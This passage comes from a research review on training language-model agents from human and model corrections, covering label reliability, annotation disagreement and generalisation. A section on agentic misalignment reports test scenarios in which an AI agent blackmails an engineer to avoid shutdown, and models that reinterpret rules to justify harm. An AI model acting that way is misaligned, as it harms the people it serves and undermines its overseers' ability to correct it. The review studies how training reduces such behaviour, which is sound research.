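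People wrote most of these answer keys. τ²-bench specifies what each customer wants and what the database should contain afterwards, and programmers wrote the tests that decided which of Lauffer and colleagues' runs to keep. On WebShop, 100 shopping goals were enough for CAFT's expert to annotate 1,600 runs step by step. People still contribute, but they do so earlier, and each answer they write is used for more runs. A mistake can therefore affect more runs too. If the reference answer to one airline task breaks the cancellation rules, the expert model can pass the error on to all 16 attempts at that task.

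An answer key isn't always necessary. Li and colleagues' expert labelled states without one, and Ye and colleagues' short takeovers worked without any check on the outcome. Fixing a bug in public software depends largely on knowledge a coding model already has, but no model can know an airline's unwritten practice on reinstating tickets until somebody at the airline writes it down.

### When no stronger model exists

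A developer whose model is already the best available has no stronger model to use as the expert. Zeng and colleagues' largest student, Gemma 4 31B, was in this position, so it also served as the expert and criticised its own runs with access to the answer key. In the first round, its success rate rose by 4.3 points on τ²-bench and 7.9 on WebShop. A second round added 1.1 points on WebShop, but on τ²-bench the rate fell from 69.4% to 65.4%, almost exactly where it had started. This is only one model, though, and the smaller Gemma students did improve in their second round.

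The expert in Gao and colleagues' experiments was also a copy of the student, but it was given a page of guidance about the task, with general strategies, tips on the tools and common mistakes. Training on the copy's actions in states the student had reached raised Qwen3-8B's success rate on WebShop from 6.6% to 73.3%. The researchers drafted the guidance by hand after reading 50 failed runs, then had GPT-5.4 refine it using successful runs by a larger Qwen model. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the method would work without any help from a stronger model.

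The human expert could write general advice instead of labeling each state herself. For example, an airline supervisor could read 50 wrongful cancellations, find what they have in common, and write, "Before you cancel, look up the fare, the purchase date and the insurance." A copy of the agent given that note could then apply it to label thousands of states.

### Where nobody has written the answer down

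Much professional work has no reference outcome, so someone has to decide what counts as a good result before a model can label anything. They can record that decision as a test. For example, the airline's rulebook allows a cancellation on four grounds, and a program can check three of them against the database: whether the customer booked within 24 hours, whether the airline cancelled the flight, and whether the ticket is business class. Once a supervisor approves that program, it can check those three grounds for every cancellation in later runs. The fourth ground, that the insurance covers the customer's reason, needs someone to read the reason and the policy.

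For messages, the supervisor could instead write grading criteria for a model to apply to each conversation, for example that the agent must admit a mistake before it offers a remedy. But criteria leave things out, as Lauffer and colleagues' tests did when they passed runs in which the agent had kept repeating the same steps. She would have to keep reading a sample of the runs that pass, because they will include the failures her criteria missed.

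The expert may still have to label hard cases by hand. For example, if a customer's father is ill and the airline's policy covers only "immediate dependants", two supervisors might well disagree about whether it applies. A model's confident answer would hide that the airline has never settled the question.

### People and models as annotators

Where either a model or a person could label the data, *Failure as a Process* (2026) left the final decision to people, because even strong models often misjudge code. It studied command-line coding agents in runs totalling more than 63,000 steps, and it describes labelling them by hand alone as "prohibitively expensive". Claude Opus 4.6 therefore drafted the labels and cited its evidence, and two people read each complete run and decided every label. The draft saves writing time, but the reviewers still have to read everything, so this arrangement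 won't scale to the volume that DAgger requires.

*AlphaDiana* (2026) compared human and model annotators by having two people and a language model each decide which of 17 types of error were present in 42 failed runs. On the 347 decisions that passed a screen for common evidence, the model agreed with a person 86.7% of the time, and the two people agreed with each other 85.0% of the time. By that measure, the model was as good as a second person. However, both percentages are inflated because most types of error are absent from most runs, which makes "absent" an easy guess. Over all 714 decisions, the chance-corrected agreement between the model and the people was only moderate, at 0.54.

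A smaller comparison was less favorable to the model. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, GPT-OSS-120B found planning in 22 of 56 steps, while the human annotator found it in 11. For the more detailed categories, the overlap between their labels scored 0.30 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. One annotator and eight runs are too few to tell whose labels were more accurate.

Judgements of whether an action helped are more directly useful for training, and Zhong and colleagues checked a few of GPT-4's by hand. All 22 steps it approved in ALFWorld were helpful, as were 38 of 49 in ScienceWorld. Llama 2 70B, a weaker model, was right about only 18 of 56 in ALFWorld, and an agent trained on its judgements performed worse than one trained by plain cloning. The choice of model can therefore matter more than whether a model or a person makes the judgements.

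Agreement is still an indirect measure, because two annotators can agree on 87% of steps and differ on the cancellations that cost the airline money. A proper test would have supervisors and a model label the same states with the same information, train one copy of the agent on each set of labels, and compare the results on new customers. It should also include a third copy, trained on the model's labels after supervisors had corrected only the irreversible steps. Cuadron and colleagues found that changes to the database make up less than a fifth of the steps in τ-bench, so these corrections would take a fraction of the work of full human labelling. They would also focus the supervisors on the steps where a wrong label does the most harm.

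## Can experts give reliable labels in states they would not have reached?

Every correction method relies on correct labels. In the earlier 50-step example, wrong labels in 5% of states made the bound on the agent's loss six times as large as with perfect labels. Experts also have the least practice in the states that most need labels, because they normally avoid them.

For example, a supervisor might label the airline agent's run after the wrongful cancellation. She knows the fare rules well, but she always checks the fare first, so she has seldom had to tell a customer that the airline cancelled a ticket by mistake. She did not choose the steps that led there, and she can't tell from the transcript whether someone else has since taken the seat. If she writes "offer to rebook the customer on the same flight", nobody acts on it, so she never learns that the flight was full. If she had handled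 the conversation herself, she would have searched for a seat, found none, and tried something else.

### Labelling afterwards compared with demonstrating

In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016), ten people each used two methods to teach a robot to push one object clear of a cluster. In one, they steered the robot through the task. In the other, they watched the robot's own attempts and afterwards labeled each state with the movement they thought the robot should have made, as in DAgger, without seeing what that movement would have done. With 60 runs of data, the robots trained on demonstrations succeeded 60% of the time and those trained on labels 40%. The labels were often inconsistent, and the participants seemed to find them hard to give.

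The researchers also compared the two approaches in 100 simulated grid worlds, using a program that knew the best move in place of a person. Corrections did better than demonstrations when the learner was too simple to copy the program exactly, and matched them when the learner was flexible enough. The program's labels were always right, so errors in people's labels may help explain why corrections did worse in the robot experiment.

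But corrections can also do worse than demonstrations when the expert is a program rather than a person. In a simulated control task that required complex recoveries, a learner trained on demonstrations matched the program, but one trained on corrections did not. The researchers also prove that on some tasks, learning from corrections can converge to a worse policy no matter how much data is available, while learning from demonstrations converges to the best one. Hard recoveries may have hurt the real robot's performance too, because once it has pushed the objects into an awkward arrangement, it needs manoeuvres that never come up in a demonstration.

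In another test on the grid worlds, the program's label was random 30% of the time. Both approaches needed more data but still matched the program eventually, because the right move remained the most common label in each square. Collecting more labels doesn't remove a mistake that people make consistently. Even random mistakes are harder to average out for a language-model agent, because two customer conversations almost never produce the same history, while the learner in the grid kept returning to the same 225 squares.

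This was a small pilot study of a motor skill. People may find it easier to say what an agent should write than which way a gripper should move.

### Adding reasons afterwards

People also find it hard to explain their actions afterwards, as ByteDance found in a failed pilot. According to the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report*, the company wanted people's reasoning in its training data because models trained only on actions tended to copy them without learning the logic behind them.

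In the think-aloud recordings that replaced the pilot, software matches the audio to the clicks, speech recognition transcribes it, a language model rewrites the transcript as coherent reasoning, and two annotators review the result. The recordings capture people's thoughts as they act, but the model's rewriting may make those thoughts tidier than they were.

This problem affects only some of what an annotator writes about a failed run. The supervisor can reliably explain why she would look up the fare, because she is making that decision now. She can also reliably write, in the agent's voice, "I cancelled without checking the fare", because she can see this in the log. But if she adds "because I assumed the ticket was refundable", she is guessing, and the agent will learn her guess as though it were its own reasoning.

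### Finding the step where a run went wrong

Most of the evidence on reliability concerns a narrower task, finding the step that caused a failure. In *CUADebug*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had two people label 204 failed runs by computer-use agents before discussing them. *TrajAudit* (2026) had two annotators label failures by coding agents, and *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) used three annotators on customer-service and coding tasks. Other projects began with labels from models. *BenchTrace* (2026) compared the labels of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and *ReCast* (2026) had three models vote on 1,496 failures.

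| Source | Annotators | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *TRAJDEBUG*, customer service | Three annotators | 0.91, corrected for chance |
| *TRAJDEBUG*, coding | Three annotators | 0.67, corrected for chance |
| *TrajAudit* | Two annotators | 0.78, corrected for chance |
| *Failure as a Process* | Two people with a model's draft | 0.78 to 0.94, corrected for chance, depending on the label |
| Zhang and colleagues | Two people with a model's diagnosis | Same step in 85.8% of runs |
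| *ReCast* | Three models | Unanimous in 51% of runs |
| *BenchTrace* | Two models | Overlap of 0.51 to 0.73, where 1 is perfect |

Some of these figures make agreement look better than it is. The coding figure from *TRAJDEBUG* leaves out runs in which all three annotators chose different steps. Two annotators who see the same draft or diagnosis may also agree because it influenced them both. That probably wasn't the main reason for agreement in *CUADebug*, because the automatic debuggers it tested matched the final human label in fewer than half of the runs. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, pairs of annotators agreed in 89% to 99% of runs on whether the agent finished the task, but that is much easier to judge.

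None of the figures measures whether experts agree on what the agent should have done instead. DAgger depends on that answer, and two experts could easily give different answers that are both right.

Annotators agree much less when they work from different definitions. In *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), three annotators marked every failure in 115 unsuccessful runs, then worked back from the end to find the earliest one the agent never recovered from. Forty-four of the runs came from an older dataset, Who&When, whose annotators had looked for the step that, if corrected, would have prevented the run from failing. The two teams chose the same step in only 16 of the 44. These runs averaged 6.7 failures each, so there were many steps to choose from. In one run, the Who&When label was step 3, where a web-browsing agent could not open some documents. But the system switched to a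 different agent and carried on until step 33, the step Barke and colleagues chose, where that agent tried to read a file that did not exist.

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (November 2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues studied 95 failures, 88 of them from Who&When. They had Claude look for the earliest error whose consequences reached the failure. In the 88 Who&When runs, Claude chose the same step as the human label 40 times, an earlier step 37 times and a later one 11 times. When it chose an earlier step, the plan usually already contained a wrong assumption that the human-labelled step only acted on. When it chose a later one, the agents had usually repaired the mistake that the person marked. Wang and colleagues have no figures for how often people would agree with Claude, so some of the differences may be Claude's own mistakes.

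They also used a simple text search and found a problem in the human labels. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, a content filter stopped the agent that coordinated the others. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had written. The annotators blamed one of the other agents in 21 of the 25. That agent may well have made a mistake too, but correcting it would not have stopped the filter. The annotators had to name a responsible agent, so they could not record a fault in the software.

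Many visible mistakes also turn out not to matter. *When to Intervene?* identified 1,403 errors in computer and web tasks, and the agents recovered from 725 of them without help, typically within two or three steps. (The students who checked these labels could see the models' answers.) An annotator who marks the first mistake she sees will therefore often mark one that did not contribute to the failure.

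### Two supervisors and one airline run

Supervisors A and B disagree about which step in the wrongful cancellation was the first wrong one. A marks the request for confirmation, because the agent should have read the booking before offering to cancel it. B marks the cancellation, because the agent could still have read the booking after the customer confirmed. A is right under Wang and colleagues' definition, and B is right under Barke and colleagues' definition.

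Suppose the airline trains on the correction of the first wrong step and on the steps before it, which the supervisor has implicitly approved.

| | After the customer gives her booking number | After she confirms |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor A | Look up the booking; don't ask for confirmation | No record |
| Supervisor B | Ask for confirmation | Look up the booking; don't cancel |

In the first situation, the model receives the same input with two different targets. If the two targets appear equally often, the logarithmic loss is lowest when the agent looks up the booking half the time and asks for confirmation the other half. If approved steps count for only a tenth as much as corrections, as in Zeng and colleagues' method, the loss is lowest when the agent looks up the booking 1/1.1, or 91%, of the time. The weighting then determines which action the agent usually takes, although the supervisors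 never discussed their disagreement.

The empty cell could do more harm. If the airline uses only A's labels and the agent still sometimes asks for confirmation first, the agent will reach the second situation without having been trained on what to do there, and it may cancel as before. The airline would do better to keep both corrections and not train on the request for confirmation as a good step. The supervisors don't need to agree on which mistake came first for this to work.

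### Whether the marked step is the one that mattered

Annotators can agree with each other and still be wrong. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) compared labels with the agent's own chance of success from each point in a run. That chance should fall at the step that decided the outcome. A person with a software-engineering background read 30 failed runs and 10 successful ones without knowing which were which. They wrongly flagged only one of the successful runs but found no mistake in seven of the failed ones. Of the 23 steps they marked in the other failed runs, only two fell in the interval that decided the run, and ten came after the point of no return. Labels from AI models had the same weakness, and one of those models, Claude Opus 5.5, gave the same answer as the person on half of the failed runs.

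This was only one annotator, and real annotators usually know that a run has failed. A late label can also be correct. The airline agent should not promise a refund even after the ticket has been cancelled, but training on that label would not have prevented the cancellation.

The *CUADebug* experiments are more encouraging. Zhang and colleagues restarted 144 failed runs one step before the human-labelled mistake. The agent completed 20 of them unaided and 46 when it was given the human diagnosis. It completed 41 when it was given an automatic diagnosis and restarted from the step the debugger had chosen. The debuggers had matched the human-labelled step in at most 29% of these runs, so a rough idea of what went wrong may be nearly as useful as the exact step. But the prompts also differed in format, and under a second, more controlled procedure the agent completed 42 runs with human diagnoses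 and 31 with automatic ones. Even with a human diagnosis, more than two thirds of the runs failed.

### Who wrote the label

Developers can't always be sure that a person wrote a human label. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reported in September that several contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. His sources were anonymous, but Mercor, which hires some of the contractors, told him it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task. Another contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst.

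The OpenAI projects that Cox describes involve judging ChatGPT's replies. Annotators of agents' runs may have even more reason to take shortcuts, since Barke and colleagues' annotators needed 20 to 24 minutes per run. A model's label isn't necessarily worse than a person's, but a developer who uses a model openly can choose a good one, give it the answer key and measure its errors. The developer can't do any of this when annotators use a model secretly. Secret use can also make the labels look more reliable than they are, because two annotators who consult the same chatbot will tend to agree, and the developer may take their agreement as a sign of quality.

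Detecting AI use is difficult. According to internal instructions that Cox obtained, reviewers of contractors' work must not use AI detectors because the detectors are unreliable. Instead, they look for repetitive wording, telltale punctuation and work finished very quickly. A developer could also mix in runs with known answers. This would expose random or malicious labels, but a contractor using a good chatbot would pass the check.

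### Making labels more reliable

Live supervision addresses some causes of unreliable labels, since the annotator sees the result of each choice. But quick reactions introduce other errors, as *ROVE* and *BEE* found when people took control of robots, and an annotator who prevents a mistake never labels the states that would have followed it.

Double review works on any state but doubles the annotation time, which was 42.7 hours for Barke and colleagues' 115 runs. It helps less if the reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose two reviewers each mislabel 10% of steps. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 1% of steps, and at most about 1.2% of the labels they agree on are wrong. If the same gap in the transcript misleads them both, 10% of the labels they agree on are still wrong. The second reviewer should therefore work without seeing the first one's labels, and ideally should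 know something the first doesn't, such as how the airline handles reinstatements.

*ReCast* saves some of this effort by sending people only the 384 runs on which its three models reached no majority, about a quarter of the total. The models could share a mistake in the other three quarters, which people don't check.

Confidence ratings are easy to collect. The annotators in *CUADebug* based theirs on whether other explanations remained plausible. Many labels with low ratings will come from unfamiliar states, where the agent most needs help. It would be better to send low-rated labels to a second expert, or to teach the agent to hand such cases to a person, than to discard them.

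The annotator can also get the feedback she lacked by testing her correction. In *TrajAudit*, annotators replaced the step they had marked with a better one, without looking at the reference solution, and the agent then continued. If the run now succeeds, the marked step contributed to the failure, though it may not have been the only cause. But some runs would succeed on a second attempt anyway, as 20 of Zhang and colleagues' 144 did, so a fair test also needs restarts without the correction. In a simulator, the supervisor could test a recovery the same way and discover that her suggested flight was full.

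*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang et al., 2026) describes PHIL, a system in which the operator wears a headset that draws the robot's planned path in the room, so the operator can spot a mistake before the robot makes it.

1. The headset shows the next 1.5 seconds of movement and updates it every half second.
2. If the plan looks wrong, the operator takes over before the robot carries it out.
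3. During the takeover, the robot keeps planning without acting, and the operator returns control when a plan looks acceptable.
4. The system pairs each rejected plan with what happened instead from the same position.
5. Training makes the robot prefer the corrected movement to the rejected plan, while it continues to learn from the original demonstrations.

The operator thus corrects the robot in a state close to those of an ordinary demonstration, before it reaches one she would have avoided. On four tasks with real robots, PHIL raised the average success rate from 44.0% with HG-DAgger to 70.3%. But the operator had no preview when collecting HG-DAgger's corrections, and the two methods also train differently. Jiang and colleagues therefore tested the preview and the training method separately, using five correction episodes for each condition. These are the average success rates over the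 four tasks, with 25 trials of each:

| Corrections | Copying, as in HG-DAgger | Preference training, as in PHIL |
|---|---|---|
| Without preview | 37% | 31% |
| With preview | 40% | 54% |
| Some of each | 52% | 12% |

The preview barely helped when the robot copied the corrections, and on towel folding it did slightly worse than no preview. It helped much more with preference training. One plausible reason is that late corrections often begin with the robot backing away from a mistake, so preference training may teach it to back away unnecessarily. In a separate test, robots trained on previewed corrections made about a tenth as many unnecessary recovery movements.

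Combining early and late corrections gave the best result for copying but by far the worst for preference training, at 12%. The low figure is hard to explain, since each kind of correction did better alone. The copying result suggests that early corrections don't replace late ones, so some labels would still have to come from states the expert would have avoided.

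## Do the gains carry over beyond the training distribution?

Even perfect labels cover only some of the situations an agent will meet. Researchers use "generalise" for anything from handling a new customer with the same request to doing a different job, so it helps to sort the tests by how much they differ from the annotated data.

| Distance | What changes | Airline example |
|---|---|---|
| New runs of the same tasks | Details and chance | Another customer wants to cancel a basic economy ticket |
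| New tasks, same tools | The request | A customer wants to move her return flight |
| New tools or surroundings | The software or the setting | The airline adopts a different booking system |
| A different kind of situation | Almost everything except the principle | The agent works for a bank and has to decide whether to close an account |

Most tests of corrections stay close to the training data. People corrected the RaC robot as it practised hanging shirts, and it was then tested on hanging more shirts. In the DAgger and CAFT studies, models gave the corrections. The DAgger students trained on software bugs from SWE-Gym and were tested on bugs from SWE-bench Verified, while CAFT's students were tested on held-out tasks. These tests provide little evidence about whether the gains carry over to unfamiliar tools.

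### New tasks and unseen tools

In *JudgeMix*, Hsieh, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the same agents on familiar and unfamiliar tools. Their method, also called JudgeMix, brings in an expert model only where the student is about to make a mistake.

1. The student proposes an action.
2. A judge accepts or rejects it. The judge is the same model as the expert and works from ten criteria, such as whether the student has read a tool's documentation before calling it and whether it has made up any values.
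3. If the judge accepts the action, the run continues with it. Otherwise the expert's action takes its place.
4. After a rejection, the system also tries out the wrong action separately and records the state it leads to.
5. The expert supplies an action for every recorded state, and the student trains on these actions.

Step 4 provides what live supervision at ByteDance could not, a label for the state that a prevented mistake would have led to. In step 5, states where the judge had accepted the student's own action can count for less. If *a*′ₜ is the expert's action in state *s*ₜ, training minimises

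*L* = −Σₜ ωₜ log π(*a*′ₜ | *s*ₜ)

where ωₜ is 1 if the judge rejected the student's action and *w*, a number between 0 and 1, if the judge accepted it. At *w* = 0 the student learns only from its mistakes.

In one benchmark, AppWorld, an assistant operates simulated phone apps by writing code. The researchers trained on 90 tasks. The ordinary test has 168 tasks with familiar apps, and a harder test has 417 tasks that each need at least one app the student has never seen. The other, AutomationBench, simulates office software. The researchers trained on tasks from five business departments and held out a sixth, customer support, whose tasks involve apps that appear nowhere else. The judge and expert were GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2, both open models, and no person labelled any steps. The table shows the success rates of a 9-billion-parameter student.

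| Training data | AppWorld, familiar apps | AppWorld, unseen apps | AutomationBench, familiar departments | AutomationBench, unseen department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2% | 15.4% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| Expert demonstrations | 77.4% | 65.0% | 17.8% | 8.6% |
| Student starts, expert finishes | 77.9% | 67.9% | 14.0% | 7.9% |
| DAgger, one round | 77.0% | 66.0% | 21.0% | 15.0% |
| JudgeMix | 78.7% | 69.8% | 28.5% | 15.1% |

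On AppWorld, training with JudgeMix raised scores by about as much on unseen apps (54.4 points) as on familiar ones (53.5 points), but training on ordinary demonstrations produced most of that gain. JudgeMix's lead over demonstrations was 1.3 points on familiar apps and 4.8 points on unseen ones (about 20 of 417 tasks). The larger lead on unseen apps fits the idea that corrections matter more further from the training data, but a smaller student with 2 billion parameters showed the opposite, leading by 8.8 points on familiar apps and 4.1 on unseen ones.

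On AutomationBench, JudgeMix beat DAgger by 7.5 points in the familiar departments but tied with it in customer support, which used unseen software. Choosing the right moments to intervene therefore made no difference there, although both methods did much better than demonstrations. DAgger may owe part of its lead over demonstrations to having more data, because the researchers kept all of its runs but discarded the expert's failed ones, and the expert completed only 19.7% of its own runs. That can't be the whole explanation, because JudgeMix also beat demonstrations even though the researchers discarded its failed runs too.

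The agents probably did well with unseen apps because they had learned to look up the information they needed. AppWorld's agents can look up the documentation for any app, and the judge rejected calls to tools whose documentation the student had not read. An airline agent that reads the manual before using a command could similarly cope with a new booking system, if that system has a manual.

The larger student did best on AppWorld at *w* = 0, with no training on steps it already got right. At *w* = 1, JudgeMix's lead over DAgger on unseen apps shrank from 3.8 points to 0.2. When the student's action is already acceptable, replacing it with the expert's changes the student's behavior without improving it. Zeng and colleagues found correct steps worth keeping, but their students trained on their own correct actions, not the expert's. The smaller student did best at *w* = 0.5. It also depended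 more on the recovery states from step 4. Without them, its success on unseen apps fell from 23.3% to 18.3%, while the larger student's fell from 69.8% to 68.2%.

### Human corrections of robots in new scenes

Robotics researchers have tested human corrections in situations further from the training distribution. In *OOPSIERECOVER*, Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026) had a person take over when a robot was failing and describe what was wrong, for example by saying that the robot should keep a mug upright while putting it down. Their system leaves the robot's policy unchanged and turns each kind of correction into a rule for choosing between movements.

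1. A vision-language model picks out the relevant objects, such as the mug and the coffee machine, and the system tracks each one as a set of points in space.
2. The model writes a cost of the form gate × (correction + λ × task). The *gate* is 1 when the rule applies and 0 otherwise. The correction term measures how badly the robot is breaking the rule, the task term favours progress, and λ sets the balance between them.
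3. The system checks the rule against the recording. The gate times the correction term should be higher just before the takeover than while the person was in control. If it is not, the model revises the rule.
4. When the robot later works alone and this score passes a threshold, its policy proposes several movements. The system predicts where each would move the objects, and the robot carries out the one with the lowest cost.

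The researchers tried three simulated kitchen tasks, with 5 to 8 corrections for each. They tested the robot from the exact starting position where the person had corrected it, from new positions in the same scene, and in new scenes. Fine-tuning the robot on the same corrections, as HG-DAgger does, helped only from the original starting position. OopsieRecover did best from new positions and in new scenes. On three real tasks, with 3 to 6 corrections each, the robot completed an average of 61.0% of a task's stages with OopsieRecover, compared with 35.1% with the next-best method. The researchers also made a rule from one correction about hitting a coffee machine's steam handle. They then steered the robot towards the handle in ten new scenes, and the system prevented the collision every time.

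The same human corrections thus carried over through OopsieRecover but not through fine-tuning. The experiment doesn't isolate the reason, because fine-tuning used only the operator's movements while OopsieRecover also used the explanation. A handful of takeovers is also very little data for fine-tuning. In simulation, OopsieRecover had the further advantage of predicting the results of each movement with the simulator's own physics.

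Chen, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Words Go a Long Way*, relied entirely on people's comments, without takeovers. In their system, ARCHITECT, Claude Opus 4.6 writes a program that controls a robot arm. When the robot fails, a person comments in ordinary language, for example telling it to hold the cup further to the left. The system rewrites the program and saves the advice as a *skill*, a short rule or piece of code. Claude reads all the saved skills before it writes the next program.

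Six participants taught the robot to stand a cup on a table and then to stand a box on a shelf. Without further corrections, the robot succeeded at the second task for four of the six when it could use the skills they had taught it on the first, and for none when it could not. The four included all three participants who had given at least two corrections on the first task, but only one of the three who had given a single correction. A robot that happens to succeed at the first task gets few corrections, so it has few skills to reuse. When participants could also correct the second task, the robot needed an average of 0.83 corrections with the saved skills and 4.67 without them. Six people and two similar tasks are a small sample, but this is direct evidence that human corrections can help with a task nobody has corrected.

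Chen and colleagues also compared human corrections with a model's. On eight other tasks, either an expert or a vision-language model corrected up to five attempts, and the robot then ran the final program ten times with objects in new positions. It succeeded in 65 of 80 runs after human corrections and in 30 of 80 after the model's. People could see problems that were hard to detect in the camera images, such as the gripper releasing an object too far above the table because the robot had misjudged the distance. The robot was tested only on the tasks that had been corrected, so it is unknown whether human corrections would also have helped more than the model's on different tasks.

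### Corrections kept in the prompt

Developers can also put corrections in a language model's prompt instead of training on them. Kumar and Cohen (2026), in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, tried this with models that plan routes through grids and mazes. The model writes its plan as a series of small steps, each with an input and an output, such as a square and the possible moves from it. On practice problems, a program with a map of the walls finds the first illegal move and adds the right answer for that step to the prompt. The prompt then stays fixed, and the model plans without the program's help.

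On an 8-by-8 grid, DeepSeek V3 reached the goal on 89% of problems when given about 2,000 characters of corrections, but on only 9% when given 20,000 characters of complete solutions. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of the corrections, because asking for the plan in small steps had already raised success to 33% before the program corrected anything. Even so, the corrections clearly helped more per character than the complete solutions, many of whose steps the model may already have known.

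Corrections from 10-by-10 mazes also helped in 15-by-15 mazes, where success rose from 9% to 49% after 120 practice problems. Between different kinds of grid, corrections about staying inside the boundary carried over, but those about the layout of the walls did not. Similarly, the airline could expect a correction like "look up the booking before changing it" to carry over to another system, but not one like "fare code Y7 is refundable."

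Kumar and Cohen then gave the corrections of DeepSeek's mistakes to two other models. When the prompt included a drawing of the maze, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced legal plans on 90% of problems and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 68%. Kumar and Cohen did not run either model on the same prompt without the corrections, so these figures do not show how much the corrections helped. With corrections of its own mistakes, Haiku produced legal plans on 59% of problems, so the corrections of DeepSeek's mistakes were at least as useful. Without the drawing, Haiku's figures were 29% with corrections of DeepSeek's mistakes and 32% with corrections of its own. This suggests that when corrections are given in a prompt, it may matter less whose mistakes they came from.

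The annotator in these experiments was a program that is always right. The share of Haiku's plans that were legal fell from 57% to 36% when the researchers randomly altered half of the program's answers, and was 35% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplied the answers instead. With a human annotator, the share might be anywhere between 35% and 57%.

### Teaching the reason as well as the action

The tests furthest from the training distribution concern an agent's conduct rather than its skill. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic trained its Claude models to avoid what it calls agentic misalignment. In the test scenarios, an AI agent in a fictional company can pursue its goal or avoid being shut down by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time, averaged over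 three scenarios.

The team first had Claude generate thousands of scenarios much like the test and trained on the responses in which it behaved well. They then repeated this, but gave Claude an added instruction while it was writing the responses, for example to think carefully about its role, to be open about its uncertainty and to leave final decisions to people. The researchers removed the instruction before training, but the responses now tended to explain why the agent was declining.

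| Training data | Size | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Right conduct in near-copies of the test | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of data, with reasons | 29 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the data with reasons | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to people with ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The agent did the right thing in all the near-copies, so the difference between 15% and 3% comes from what it wrote about its choice. In the last row's conversations, a user faces the dilemma and asks Claude for advice, while Claude has no tools and nothing of its own at stake. Training on these conversations worked as well on the test as training on the largest set of near-copies, with about 1/28 as much data.

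Training on near-copies of the test did not reduce misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's held-out automated audits, while the model trained on advice scored best overall on an older version of those audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training close to a test is risky because it lowers measured misalignment on that test without much improving behaviour in general, which makes the remaining problems harder to detect. An airline could make the same mistake by training its agent on twenty variants of one test conversation and then taking a perfect score on that test as evidence that the agent follows the airline's rules.

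Models wrote these data, while people contributed the instructions and Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. The quality of the answers also mattered a great deal. As the last step in producing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, the rate of misaligned actions stayed at 19%, so unfamiliar scenarios alone were not enough. The experiments cover a few fictional scenarios and one company's models. They also used examples of good conduct rather than corrections of the agent's mistakes, so they are stronger evidence for adding reasons to annotations than for any particular way of choosing which states to annotate.

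Reasons may help because a set of good actions usually fits several principles, and a reason identifies which one is meant. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this by training two copies of a Llama model, each on documents explaining the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One set of documents attributed the preferences to a belief in affordable goods, and the other to a fondness for American culture. Both copies then trained on identical conversations about cheese. Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper things when asked about art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

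The airline's labels have the same ambiguity. Five hundred corrections of "look up the booking" fit both the rule "look up the booking before cancelling" and the broader rule "check the facts before doing anything you can't undo". If the airline later gives the agent a tool for deleting customer accounts, only the broader rule will cover it. A supervisor can tell the agent which rule she had in mind by adding one sentence of explanation.

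Li and colleagues also tested the approach on agentic misalignment. They trained models on documents explaining a set of principles and then on simple conversations that followed them. Misaligned actions fell from 68% to 5% for one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% for another. Training only on conversations in which the model reasoned about the principles reduced the rates to 48% and 14%. But with much more conversation data, the second model reached nearly zero without the documents, so the main benefit of explaining the principles first may be that the model needs fewer conversations.

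They also compared three versions of the document: five bare rules, the same rules with explanations, and the same rules with many sub-rules. Both additions reduced misaligned actions, but explanations were better at preventing models from reinterpreting a rule to justify a harmful act. One model did this in 20% of cases with bare rules, 12% with sub-rules and 2% with explanations. Here too, models generated the training documents.

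### Does supervised training only memorise?

Most of the methods for learning from corrections use supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce a given answer. If that kind of training encourages memorising, then corrections will carry over poorly however well experts choose and explain them. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, made the best-known case for this view. (SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning and RL for reinforcement learning.)

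The experiments used two tasks with changeable rules. In a card game, the model combined four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model followed directions through a city. It used compass directions in training and had to use "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt stated the new rule each time. Both methods started from the same partly trained Llama model and used the same amount of computing. The table gives the results under the new rules when the model received text only.

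| Task | Before | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, success | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation, correct steps | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

The pattern was the same when the model had to read the cards or recognise landmarks from images. But reinforcement learning failed when applied directly to the original model, because the model's answers were too disorganised to score. It also couldn't rescue a model that had already had too much supervised training. An airline following this advice would therefore still need some good examples or corrections to begin with.

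Several later papers trace the problem to the training data instead of the method. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, attribute much of the failure to training in which the instructions never change, so the model can succeed in training without using them. When they varied the instructions and included written reasoning in the examples, supervised training matched or beat reinforcement learning on their tests. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts the gap for models that handle images and proposes to close it by filtering the training data.

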